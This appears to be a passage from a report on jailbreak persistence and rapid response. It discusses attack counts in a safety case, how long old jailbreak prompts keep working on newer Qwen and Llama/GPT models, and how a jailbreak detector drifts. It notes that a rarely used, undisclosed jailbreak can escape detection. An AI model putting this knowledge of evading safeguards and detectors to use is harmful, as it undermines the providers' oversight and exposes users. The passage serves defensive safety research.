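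In the safety-case example, a public jailbreak that worked for a week caused about 0.03 additional successful attacks. Fixing it within a day would reduce that to about 0.004. But the 16 to 24 hours start only when the provider knows about the jailbreak. Sangfor relies on people to find new techniques through customer reports, its own tests, research papers and online forums, because automatic detection has proved unreliable. An attacker who tells nobody about a jailbreak and rarely uses it might keep it for much longer.

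Responding quickly also doesn't help if the attacker needs only one success. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response best suited to cases where each successful attack does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers.

### How long jailbreaks keep working

No published study appears to measure how long individual jailbreaks keep working as a provider updates its model. The closest evidence is mixed. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and found that newer models in the same family were generally less vulnerable. It tested methods rather than a fixed set of saved prompts, so it doesn't show how many old prompts stopped working.

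In *JailBound*, however, old prompts still worked on a new generation of models. Prompts prepared on a Qwen2.5 model succeeded 51% of the time on average across five newer Qwen3.5 models, compared with 44% across five other Qwen2.5 models. The models differ in size, so the newer generation isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

Piet and colleagues studied how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When they retrained a detector every week on its own earlier verdicts, the share it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts.

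Jailbreaks seem to have changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up, but the data may make the change look slower than it was. Many of the examples came from JailbreakChat, and Piet and colleagues sampled them according to their total votes. An old jailbreak could therefore keep appearing in the data after it had stopped working, unless its supporters changed their votes. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.
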